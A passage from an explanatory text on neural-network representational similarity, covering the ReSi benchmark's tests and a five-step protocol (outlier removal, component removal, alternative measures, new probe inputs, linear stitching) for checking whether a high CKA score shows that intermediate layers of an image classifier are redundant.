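The first two tests take the known answer from the networks' predictions, which may differ only because of the final classification layer. The other tests take it from how the researchers trained or built the networks, but networks trained differently may not have learned different things. In the test of depth, shortcut connections could make distant layers more alike than nearby ones, so the benchmark controls for them.

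These tests measure different abilities, so there is little reason to expect one similarity measure to do best on all of them. None did in the smaller comparison by Ding and colleagues. The ReSi benchmark is therefore meant to help researchers choose a measure for a particular application. For example, a researcher who wants to detect planted clues should give most weight to the fourth test.

None of the six tests includes a network that someone has altered to change its similarity score, so a measure could do well on all of them and still be easy to manipulate.

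### A protocol for one claim

Suppose that layers 3 and 7 of a 12-layer image classifier have a CKA of 0.92 on 10,000 test images, and a researcher concludes that layers 4 to 7 add little. The researcher has already confirmed that the score is well above chance. Layers 3 and 12, which nobody considers similar, have a CKA of 0.40 and serve as a reference. Five further checks, none of which needs a new network, would test the conclusion:

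1. Drop extreme inputs. Remove the 1% of images that lie furthest from the average in either layer, then the top 10%, and compute CKA again. Removing the same number of random images provides a control. If the score falls to about 0.40 only when the extreme images go, the researcher should withdraw the claim for the remaining images.
2. Drop the top components. Remove the largest principal component from both layers, then the next few. If CKA falls to about 0 after the first removal, the claim shrinks to "layers 3 and 7 share their strongest pattern". That may still matter, since the pattern could be the one that separates the classes.
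3. Change the measure. Compute Procrustes similarity and nearest-neighbour overlap, and CCA if there are many more images than neurons. High CKA with low neighbour overlap suggests that the layers arrange the classes alike but differ in the details within each class.
4. Change the probe inputs. Use blurred images and a different dataset, preferably chosen by someone with no stake in the answer. If the score stays high only on the original images, the claim applies only to images of that kind.
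5. Test the function. Feed layer 3's activations into layer 8 through a linear stitch that learns to reproduce layer 7's activations. On new images, count how often the shortened network gives the same label as the original. For comparison, feed layer 7 into layer 8 through a stitch trained in the same way.

The direction of the stitch matters in the last check, because replacing layer 3's activations with layer 7's could succeed only because layer 7 has already separated the classes. Replacing layer 7's activations with layer 3's tests whether the network can do without the layers in between.

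Least squares finds the best linear match between the two layers exactly, so a poor match cannot be the result of poor training. But the closest match in activations may not give the closest outputs, so the researcher should also try a stitch trained on the original network's outputs.

The fifth check determines whether layers 4 to 7 add little. If the stitch from layer 7 preserves 99% of the labels and both stitches from layer 3 preserve only 70%, the researcher should withdraw the claim, even if CKA stayed at 0.92 in every other check. If the stitches do equally well, a linear map can replace layers 4 to 7 with little effect on the labels, at least for images like those in the test.
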